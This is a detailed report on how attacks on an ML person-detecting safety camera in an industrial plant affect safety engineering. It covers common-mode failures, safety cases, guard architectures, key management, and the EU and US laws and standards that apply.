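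A false "person" detection needs the same analysis. The University of York's *Impact of security on safety* notes that an attacker could trigger a vehicle's emergency brake in the middle of a junction, where stopping is dangerous. If the plant's machine lifts loads, a forged "person" detection could stop it with a load hanging above a walkway. Such a machine needs a stop function that first brings the load to a safe position.

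### Attackers do not have failure rates

Safety engineers estimate how often rare accidents happen by multiplying rates. Suppose a fault blinds the camera for one minute every ten years, and somebody stands in the danger area 1% of the time. The two coincide about once in 1,000 years. An attacker who can see the camera's pictures will wait until somebody is there, so engineers can't count on that 100-fold reduction.

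Accidental faults are also spread out over a fleet. If 500 plants use the same camera model, each has about a one-in-five-million chance of being blind in any given minute, and no engineer would plan for all 500 going blind together. But an attacker with a stolen update key could blind them all at once.

On 29 December 2025, during frost and snowstorms, an attacker disabled equipment at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, the attacker logged in to controllers with default passwords. At most of the farms, the attacker then uploaded firmware with 240 invalid bytes where the program starts, which made the controllers restart endlessly. The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid operators lost contact with them. In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the campaign had also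 reached a second heat and power plant, by a route that involved a private mobile data network.

Some of the controllers at the farms could check firmware signatures, but nobody had enabled the check. An engineer who read only the manufacturer's documentation would have thought that a requirement for signed firmware was met. The engineer therefore needs evidence from the installed device, such as a failed attempt to load unsigned firmware. Even that test would not have revealed a flaw that let attackers bypass the check, so the engineer also has to compare the firmware version with published vulnerabilities.

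*Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) explains that the hazards stay the same when engineers take attackers into account, but judgements about likelihood change. It recommends adding explicit threat models to the description of the system's environment. For the camera, such a model would state the attacker's access, equipment and time, and how many devices one successful attack may affect. Limiting the number of affected devices is one reason to give each camera its own key.

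### When two channels share one weakness

Suppose two cameras watch the same area, and each misses one person in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same person with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. Now let *s* be the probability that a single cause has defeated both. The probability that both miss the person becomes

*s* + (1 − *s*) × 10⁻⁸.

If *s* is also one in 10,000, the result is about 10⁻⁴, so the second camera adds almost nothing. Adding more cameras with the same weakness would not help either.

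Two cameras of the same type share the weaknesses described earlier, so *s* includes the chance that one printed pattern fools both or that one exploit works on both. If they share a key, *s* also includes the chance that an attacker has copied the key. Nobody can measure these chances, but they would have to total less than 10⁻⁸ for the second camera to provide most of its calculated benefit. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use the same two figures and argue that nobody can validate the independence that the multiplication assumes.

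Buying from two suppliers reduces *s* by less than one might expect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and again found substantial common failures. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) found that different models' errors are also correlated, particularly when the models share algorithms, training data or a foundation model. Two camera makers might well train on the same public dataset of images of people.

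*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) adds that it matters whether two channels fail in the same way. If two cameras both report a person's position wrongly, they will probably disagree, and the controller can detect the error. If they report only "person" or "no person", two cameras that miss somebody will always agree, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

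Repeated pictures from one camera have the same problem. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that is right in 80% of frames and decides by majority vote over several. With three frames and independent errors, the majority would be right 90% of the time. But a worker half hidden behind a pallet is just as hidden in the next frame, so the real gain would be smaller.

Separation works where engineers can achieve it. At some of the Polish farms, the operator's computer had a different administrator password. The attacker tried to break into those computers but failed, and they were not damaged. Keys are the easiest to separate, because each camera can generate its own. Models are much harder to separate. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) observes that developers generally use machine learning where no other method performs as well, so a truly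 dissimilar second solution may not exist.

### The safety case

A safety case sets out why a system's test results are sufficient, which a list of requirements and results leaves out. Hawkins and colleagues define it as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have long had to produce one.

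The argument is a tree with a claim at the top, such as "the machine does not restart while a person is in the marked area". Narrower claims below it together imply the top claim, and each branch ends in evidence. Every step also needs a justification. For example, if the staged restarts all took place in summer, the argument must include a reason why the result also applies to workers in winter coats.

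Bloomfield and colleagues sketch such a tree for a smart sensor and examine how the possibility of attack changes each claim. The claim that the device will remain safe in future must cover new attacks as well as worn parts. Attackers could also tamper with the evidence, for example by compromising a test tool so that it leaves out the failures it finds. At the plant, somebody could delete the pictures in which the camera missed a person before the inspector counts the misses.

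### AMLAS: a safety case for the learned component

A safety case for conventional software can be based on comparing the program with its specification. A learned component, such as a person detector, needs a different argument because nobody can specify exactly which arrangements of pixels show a person. AMLAS, a method developed at the University of York, builds this argument in six stages.

| Stage | Result for the plant's camera |
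|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The camera's task: recognise anyone in the marked area before a restart |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets: at most one miss in 400, in any pose and in all the hall's lighting conditions |
| 3. Data | Pictures from the camera's mounting height, from all shifts, including people who crouch or stand behind pallets |
| 4. Learning | A trained model, with reasons for choosing it and results on an internal test set |
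| 5. Verification | Results on separate pictures that had no influence on training |
| 6. Deployment | Tests with the real controller and machine, and monitoring of assumptions such as the light level |

Each stage produces part of the argument, and a bad result sends the team back to an earlier stage. If verification shows that the model misses people who crouch, the developers may need more pictures of them, or the safety engineers may have to fence off the corner where they crouch. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends the method to systems that learn by trial and error.

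One example requirement in the AMLAS guidance is to detect people in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. This would be a poor target for the plant. If the area is empty at 999 of 1,000 restarts, a camera that always reports "no person" is 99.9% accurate. Hawkins and colleagues themselves warn against relying on a single measure. The requirement in the table above counts only the people missed.

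Test pictures can also make a model look better than it is. Darvishi warns against randomly splitting one long recording into training and test sets, because neighbouring samples are nearly identical. The plant should test on days, workers and, if possible, halls missing from the training pictures. It should also test the 8-bit model that runs on the camera, because converting the weights to 8-bit integers changes the model's behaviour.

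In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to a pedestrian detector that triggers a car's emergency brake in a simulator. The method calls for 34 pieces of evidence, and the safety case became large even though the team allowed only a minimal range of driving conditions. The safety case is public, so other developers can reuse it. The team left out attacks because the automotive safety standard it followed excludes them. Under AMLAS, developers should consider wrong inputs caused by an adversary, but the method covers only the learned component, so claims about keys, messages and the motor belong in the safety case for the whole machine.

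### Where a proof of execution fits

In the tree that Bloomfield and colleagues drew, one claim is that the device the customer receives is equivalent to the device that somebody evaluated. They call this claim tricky to support when a digital system undergoes "small" changes. Attestation supports it at the time of the check, and a proof of execution supports it for each answer. The argument for the plant could run as follows:

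1. The model with identifier *D* missed nobody in 1,250 staged restarts.
2. The token shows that this answer came from a complete run of the approved program with *D*.
3. The conditions at this restart resemble those in the tests.
4. Therefore the tested miss rate applies to this answer.

The proof establishes only the second step, and without it the test results might describe a different model. The first step depends on the quality of the tests. The third needs evidence from the field, because a dirty lens would undermine the conclusion even if every token remained valid. Such evidence includes light meter readings, checks that nobody has moved the camera, and regular comparisons of the model's answers with what people on site saw.

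### Guarding the model or assuring it

Engineers disagree about how much a system's safety argument should rely on a learned model. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two positions, which they call dependability and trustworthiness. Under dependability, the model may do useful work, but a simpler component guards it, and the main safety claim is about that component. Under trustworthiness, developers try to show that the model itself deserves trust. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) object that attention has drifted from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and argue for emphasizing safe use instead.

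A guard's main advantage is that people can verify it. Jackson and colleagues cite the Boeing 777, in which a complex controller flies the aircraft while a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps it within the limits of the simpler design. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers it reasonable to keep machine learning out of guards. A guard needs higher assurance than the component it monitors, and a learned guard might be impossible to verify.

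Jackson and colleagues doubt that a conventional guard can work for perception. They argue that it can meet only two of its three requirements, which are to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary, and to catch the real dangers. A LiDAR guard that reacts to every close reflection brakes for snowflakes. One that ignores scattered reflections may miss a motorcycle, and a filter that can tell them apart makes the guard too complex to verify. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) states that in uncontrolled settings only neural networks can find pedestrians in camera images. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) reports a related objection by Jha and colleagues, who expect the main system to perceive more than its monitor. If the two disagree, the monitor may well be the one that is wrong.

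Advocates of assuring the model directly also argue that caution has drawbacks. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* criticises current certifiable methods for always assuming the worst possible human movement. It proposes a framework that predicts a person's movement as a region containing the true position with a chosen probability, and that flags inputs unlike the training data. These probabilities hold only while new images resemble those used for calibration, and an attacker will try to make them differ.

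Jackson and colleagues propose a compromise in which the complex software finds the evidence and a small monitor only checks it. Every LiDAR reading shows an unobstructed line from the sensor to the point of reflection. The main software selects signed readings that cover the path ahead, and the monitor checks that they are genuine and dense enough. In the plant, a depth sensor above the machine could supply such evidence. If signed readings a few centimetres apart all reach the floor, nobody is standing there. A camera picture offers less direct evidence. An attacker who falsifies the sensor's distance readings would still defeat the check.

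Altendorf, a manufacturer of sawing machines, developed a camera system that recognises hands near the blade and lowers the blade below the table within a fraction of a second. At every start, the system must also detect both of the operator's hands before the blade can turn. IFA (2024), the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, tested the system with different skin colours, dirt, tattoos, lighting and hand positions. It passed, but the institute classified it as an assistance system rather than a protective device, because a protective device would require proof that it recognises every hand in every work situation. The conventional blade guard has to stay on the saw. In May 2026, Altendorf's *HAND GUARD* (2026) still described the product as a safety assistance system.

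The decision favours the guard, but the case also shows that a simple device can fail to protect people who adjust it incorrectly. According to IFA, incorrectly adjusted blade guards repeatedly lead to serious injuries, which the camera can help prevent.

For the plant, the guard seems the better choice because a pressure mat can detect weight without recognising a person. A dropped crate will also stop the machine, but such false stops are tolerable in a factory, though they would not be on a motorway. The camera adds protection beyond the mat, where its requirement is low enough to verify by testing. A vehicle in traffic has no equivalent of the mat, so its developers have to make claims about the model.

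### Updates, lost keys and machines that last for decades

A safety case describes one version of a system. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update, and Jackson and colleagues point out that statistical evidence from operation becomes invalid as soon as the code changes.

A new model could first run alongside the old one without controlling the machine, which AMLAS calls a shadow deployment. At one plant, a person is present at a restart only once in 100 days, so collecting 1,250 such cases would take about 340 years, or 250 days across 500 plants. A supplier that updates its model every few months would never collect enough cases before the next update, so it has to rely mainly on staged tests and stored pictures.

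Security patches cannot wait that long. The supplier can reduce the conflict by keeping the communication software separate from the proven function. If a patch changes only the communication software, the tokens will show the same function and model as before, and the accuracy tests remain valid. The supplier still has to check timing and memory use. When all the software is in one firmware image with a single hash, the verifier cannot distinguish a harmless patch from a new decision rule.

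If somebody copies one camera's key, the controller has to reject that key and treat the camera as missing until a replacement arrives. If all cameras share the key, rejecting it stops every plant at once, so the owners will be tempted to keep accepting it. Theft of the supplier's signing key is worse, because an attacker could then sign firmware for the whole fleet. The supplier can prepare a replacement key by storing the hash of a second public key in each camera from the start and keeping the matching private key offline. A supplier may also go out of business, leaving nobody able to sign a patch. A buyer can ask for a deposited copy of the key, but an attacker could steal that copy too.

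An industrial machine may run for 30 years. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that security controls weaken as attackers and technology improve, which may greatly affect how long equipment can stay in service. A camera that is secure today may therefore need replacing long before the machine does. Today's signature schemes may also have to be replaced by quantum-resistant ones, which can be far too slow for the camera's present chip. The plant should buy a camera that can be replaced separately and a controller with room for longer keys and signatures. The safety case should set a deadline for reviewing the threat model and state what happens to the machine if nobody reviews it by then.

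## What laws and standards require

Laws set minimum requirements that the camera's supplier must meet to sell it, and technical standards describe ways to meet them. Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them. In the European Union, authorities presume that a product meets a legal requirement if it follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal for that purpose. Without such a standard, the manufacturer may need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to examine products.

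Three European laws matter most for the camera. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines and their safety components. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security requirements for nearly all products with a data connection. The AI Act sets requirements for AI systems with high-risk uses, which include many safety functions. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed parts of the AI Act and changed how it treats machines. As a result, most of the relevant duties do not yet apply in December 2026.

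| Date | What begins to apply | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | CRA: reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | In force |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, replacing the Machinery Directive of 2006 | Adopted |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: requirements for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as recruitment | Adopted |
| 11 December 2027 | CRA: security requirements for products | Adopted |
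| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: requirements for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Adopted |
| By 2 August 2028 | Matching requirements for AI in machines, under the Machinery Regulation | The European Commission still has to adopt them |

The old directive covers the camera until 20 January 2027. If the camera connects to the internet by radio, it must also meet security rules for radio equipment that have applied since August 2025. Those rules protect networks, personal data and payments, so they do little to ensure that a "no person" result is genuine.

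### Protection against corruption in the Machinery Regulation

Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation lists the essential safety requirements. A new section, 1.1.9, covers "corruption", which includes accidental and intentional changes. Several requirements apply directly to the camera.

| Requirement | Consequence for the camera |
|---|---|
| Connecting another device must not lead to a hazardous situation (1.1.9) | A counterfeit sensor must not be able to keep the machine running |
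| Safety-critical software and data need adequate protection against corruption (1.1.9) | Firmware, weights and the threshold for "person" need protection against malware and bit flips |
| The machine must be able to identify its safety software at all times (1.1.9) | The plant can find out which firmware and model are installed |
| The machine must collect evidence of interventions in its software or configuration (1.1.9) | The system records updates and tampering |
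| Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties, where the risks call for it (1.2.1) | A forged or replayed "no person" must not start the machine |
| A failed network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation (1.2.6) | The controller treats a missing answer as "person" |
| If part of a protective device fails, the moving parts must stop or be unable to start (1.4.3) | A crashed camera prevents a restart |

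The requirement about connected devices also applies to the sensor cable, which VECODI's proofs do not cover, so a supplier could not rely on such proofs alone to meet it.

Other requirements are weaker than they appear. For example, displaying a version number might satisfy the duty to identify the software, but malware could keep displaying the old number. The regulation neither requires nor prohibits attestation, which would identify the software more reliably.

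The laws also cover attacks by the owner less thoroughly. Section 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation refers to third parties, and a shift manager who tampers with a machine to reduce stops is arguably not a third party. The CRA protects data and programs against changes the user has not authorised, but here the user may be making the changes. Other sections of the Machinery Regulation partly close this gap, since section 1.1.9 covers intentional corruption by anyone and section 1.4.1 requires that protective devices not be easy to bypass.

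### Who has to examine the camera

The camera's category determines how strictly others must check it. Part A of the regulation's Annex I includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Part B includes protective devices that detect people. The camera clearly fits Part B, but it is uncertain whether it also fits Part A, because its weights do not change after training.

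Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* (2025) notes that most deployed models have fixed parameters, but argues that the regulation concerns a system's capabilities, not only when it learns. It concludes that even a pre-trained model may count if it adapts its behaviour during operation. This is the interpretation of a company that sells testing services. The plant's detector applies the same calculation to every picture, so it would be a doubtful case even under this reading.

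The European Commission is preparing a guide to the Machinery Regulation that could settle the matter, although the guide will not be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's group of machinery experts endorsed the chapter on corruption on 5 November 2026, but the editors had not agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions.

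According to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), products in Part A always need a notified body. For products in Part B, the manufacturer can declare compliance itself, but only if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Until such standards exist for protection against corruption, the camera will need a notified body under either reading. A supplier that holds a certificate under the old directive can keep it until it expires and obtain a supplementary certificate for the new requirements.

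### EN 50742: the missing standard for machines

EN 50742 should fill this gap. The Estonian standards body's entry, EVS's *prEN 50742* (2025), describes its scope as hardware, software and data that could influence a machine's safety, and includes malicious actions by third parties. The Commission's experts expected publication in October 2026. On 5 October, IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reported that the final draft was still in its last vote. The standard will give a presumption of conformity only after it is published and the EU lists it in the Official Journal.

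Under the draft, a manufacturer first identifies the parts whose corruption would endanger people. It then estimates how exposed they are, what skills an attacker might have and how much time the attacker would get. These estimates give a safety-related security level, from 0 for a completely isolated network to 3 for a highly probable attack, which determines the protection for each safety function. For the camera, the estimate should include the years when the plant's own staff have access to the housing.

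According to IBF Solutions, the measures include secure boot, protected updates, and checks that commands come from an authorised source and have not been altered in transit. If the machine detects altered safety data, it must enter a safe state. IBF lists both checksums and digital signatures as ways to detect manipulation, but the camera needs a MAC or a signature to detect deliberate forgery.

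The draft also requires readable logs of interventions, with enough documentation for others to interpret them. If a device cannot reasonably keep a digital record, physical evidence such as a broken seal is acceptable. A cheap seal on the camera's housing and cable could reveal a swapped sensor, provided someone inspects the seal.

Manufacturers can instead follow the IEC 62443 standards for industrial security. This second route suits suppliers that already use them for other products.

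### The AI Act's Article 15

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives, as summarised in the European Commission's *Article 15*. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, and the system should be resilient to errors and faults. The law firm Lewis Silkin quotes the requirement to resist third parties who try to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities.

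The article lists threats that the Machinery Regulation does not. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must, where appropriate, take measures against manipulated training data, manipulated pre-trained components and adversarial examples. For the camera, these threats would include the printed jacket and a trigger hidden in the model, and proofs of execution would not help against either.

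However, Article 15 will not apply directly to the camera. The European Union's Digital Omnibus moved machinery to a list of products to which most of the AI Act applies only through product-specific laws. The Commission must therefore add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Article 15 and the AI Act's other rules for high-risk systems, including those on logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. For about 18 months before then, the Machinery Regulation may apply without explicitly mentioning adversarial examples, although its general duty to reduce risks still covers a camera that fails to detect people.

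Article 15 will still apply directly to some other embedded devices, including AI safety components of medical devices, from August 2028. According to the law firm Cooley, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a device model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This could give manufacturers a reason to avoid improving old devices.

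The Omnibus also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A function that only assists the user does not count. The plant's camera confirms that nobody is in danger before a restart, so calling it an "assistance system" would not exclude it from the definition.

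Article 15 does not specify how to measure robustness or how much is enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in the article and is meant to inform the standards and measurement methods that will put it into practice. Until those standards and methods exist, a supplier cannot look up whether a miss rate of one in 400 is appropriate.

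### The Cyber Resilience Act

The CRA applies to hardware and software whose intended or foreseeable use involves a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. Budapest Business Journal's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that this includes components sold separately. The camera therefore falls under the CRA even if its only connection is a cable to the machine's controller.

From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to protect the integrity of stored, transmitted and processed data, as well as commands, programs and configuration. Their products must report corruption and record security-relevant activity. Manufacturers must also handle vulnerabilities and supply security updates during a stated support period. These duties cover the picture buffer, the model and the "no person" message, but how much protection each needs depends on the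 manufacturer's risk assessment. Most manufacturers may assess their own products, but the Act sets stricter procedures for some categories classed as important or critical.

The reporting duties already apply, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced in September. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines. If the camera's supplier learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the camera's network code, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. For a severe incident that affects the product's security, the final report is due within a month.

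A flaw that researchers have demonstrated but nobody has exploited does not trigger this duty. A model's ordinary failure to detect a person does not trigger it either, because the CRA concerns security, not the model's accuracy.

### Medical devices and operational technology in the United States

American rules vary by sector. A wearable that uses a model to detect irregular heartbeats can be a medical device, in which case the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews it before sale. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set security requirements for medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. The manufacturer must submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities, show reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and list its software components.

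The FDA's nonbinding guidance is more detailed. It recommends that devices check incoming data, accept only authenticated firmware, and record security events. It also recommends verifying the integrity of code while the device is running it, which comes closer to process integrity than the European requirements do. One of its examples, intrusion-detection software, would be too demanding for many microcontrollers. The guidance does not recommend that the device attach evidence to each result.

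The camera in the plant is part of its operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical processes. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries published principles for using AI in such systems. The agencies advise operators of critical infrastructure to understand the risks of AI, consider whether it suits the task, test and govern it, and maintain human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. They also advise against letting large language models make safety decisions.

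This guidance is voluntary, and no authority checks whether operators follow it. The plant's arrangement would fit the guidance well, because the pressure mat can stop the machine without the camera and the controller treats a missing result as "person".

### Security standards for industrial and consumer devices

IEC 62443 is a family of standards for industrial automation. Part 4-1 covers the supplier's development process, part 3-3 covers whole systems, and part 4-2 covers individual components such as the camera. Part 4-2 requires a component to check the length and content of incoming data, which would stop an oversized picture from overflowing its buffer. It also covers the integrity of messages and stored software, secure boot in embedded devices, and outputs that go to a predetermined state ("person", for the camera) when normal operation fails.

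The standard defines four security levels. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 against attackers with extensive resources and specialist skills. Buyers can require a level in a contract, and independent laboratories can certify products. The levels describe resistance to attack and do not limit how often a person detector may be wrong.

*Safety meets Cybersecurity*, a page from the industrial electronics maker Phoenix Contact, notes that ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, two main traditional standards for the safety of machine controls, contain no comparable security rules. Separate technical reports cover how safety and security are connected.

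ETSI EN 303 645 covers consumer devices such as doorbells and baby monitors. It bans universal default passwords and contains provisions on updates, secure communication, input checks and software integrity. It recommends secure boot but does not require it. The standard does not cover the plant's camera, though it would cover a doorbell with the same chip and model.

Since April 2024, Britain has required consumer products to follow three of the standard's basic ideas: unique or user-chosen passwords, a contact for reporting vulnerabilities, and a published period of security support. The password rule addresses the weakness that attackers used at the Polish wind and solar farms, though the controllers there were industrial equipment, not consumer products.

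### Functional safety standards for AI

Functional safety standards are meant to ensure that a control system performs its safety function even when something fails. They traditionally assume that engineers can specify what the software should do, which is difficult for a person detector. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, explains this problem but sets no requirements.

The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for class I. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra tests or supervision by a conventional component. For class III, no known methods provide enough assurance. The report also distinguishes between AI that makes safety decisions and AI that has no influence on them. The camera's learned model determines whether a restart is safe, so the camera would most likely belong in class II, with the pressure mat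 as one of the additional measures.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is a three-part follow-up intended to turn this approach into requirements, with guidance and worked examples. It could eventually give suppliers and notified bodies a common basis for judging a camera like this one, but a technical specification does not become law by itself.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. It extends the existing standards for failures in vehicle electronics and for hazards that arise even when nothing has failed, such as a camera not detecting a pedestrian in fog. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the AI system, manage its data, test it, monitor it in use and support the result with a safety argument. Protection against attackers is covered mainly by a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, so vehicle developers have to combine the two.

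### Evidence for each inference

Most of these laws and standards require secure design, updates and records of security events, but none requires a device to prove that the intended model produced a particular answer.

| Instrument | Inputs | Process | Outputs | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Connected devices must not create hazards | Protection of software and data | Safe response to failures | Interventions and software versions; in some systems, decisions |
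| AI Act | Resistance to adversarial examples | Resilience to faults and model poisoning | Resistance to alteration; stated accuracy | Automatic event logs |
| CRA | Integrity of data | Integrity of programs and settings | Integrity of transmitted data | Security-relevant activity |
| FDA guidance | Checks on incoming data | Authenticated firmware, checks on running code | Authenticated communication | Security events |
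| IEC 62443-4-2 | Checks on length and content | Software and boot checks | Message integrity, predetermined state | Security events |
| ETSI EN 303 645 | Checks on incoming data | Software integrity | Secure communication | Checks on any usage data collected |

Some of these requirements protect individual answers. Under the draft of EN 50742, for example, the controller should detect a forged or altered message. But a camera can meet this requirement by authenticating whatever its application sends, even if no inference took place.

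The Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring evidence for individual decisions. Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for one year, but only if the systems are partly or fully autonomous and their behaviour or logic can evolve. The camera's uncertain classification therefore matters here too. The records serve only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so an insurer could not use this rule to demand them.

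The plant could keep such records, but the camera could not store them itself. At one answer every 1.5 seconds, the camera produces about 21 million entries a year. At 50 bytes each, these take up about 1 GB, and storing every 9,216-byte picture would require another 194 GB. If the camera checks only ten restarts a day, a year's pictures take up 34 MB. The regulation does not specify whether the records must contain pictures.

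The duty to record a decision does not require a signature on each record. A log entry that reads "no person, 9:01" could satisfy it even if malware wrote the entry, unless an authority decides that the log is safety-critical data and needs protection. A supplier could avoid this uncertainty by storing the tokens from a proof of execution, or by signing a running hash of the model's outputs once a minute.

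Words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" also allow stricter demands. A notified body might decide that a particular camera needs a proof of execution because an attack would be likely and its consequences severe. A supplier of a low-risk device could reasonably argue that secure boot and authenticated messages are enough.

### What industry and regulators say about cost

Manufacturers mainly complain that their duties take effect before the standards are ready. At the expert group's meeting in April 2026, the European Commission reported that many position papers called for a delay to the Machinery Regulation's security provisions to align them with the Cyber Resilience Act. The two sets of requirements begin almost eleven months apart, and a supplier may have to prepare evidence for the same camera twice. The Commission replied that it did not expect a delay and was giving priority to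 the missing standards. A manufacturers' representative suggested preparing a "Plan B".

European Union lawmakers accepted a similar argument about the AI Act. They acknowledged in the Omnibus that the late arrival of standards and national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that keeping the original dates risked a significant increase in costs, which they did not quantify. Removing machinery from the AI Act's direct scope also spares manufacturers from satisfying two overlapping laws, but they will not know the replacement requirements until the Commission adopts them. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the EU also plans a separate request for standards on AI in machinery, which will take more time.

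The Commission kept the CRA's reporting date but issued guidance to explain the law. The draft guidance drew over 250 responses, and the Commission published the final version in July 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels issues guidance to support businesses' implementation of EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

The case for delaying the paperwork is stronger than the case for delaying the technology. Secure boot added about 50 milliseconds to start-up in the tests described earlier, and a MAC takes a small fraction of a millisecond. Producing evidence for every inference takes longer. On VECODI's board, signing each answer would add about 0.7 metres to the distance a person can walk before the machine stops, so a general duty to sign every result could force a plant to choose between a larger safety area and a more powerful chip.
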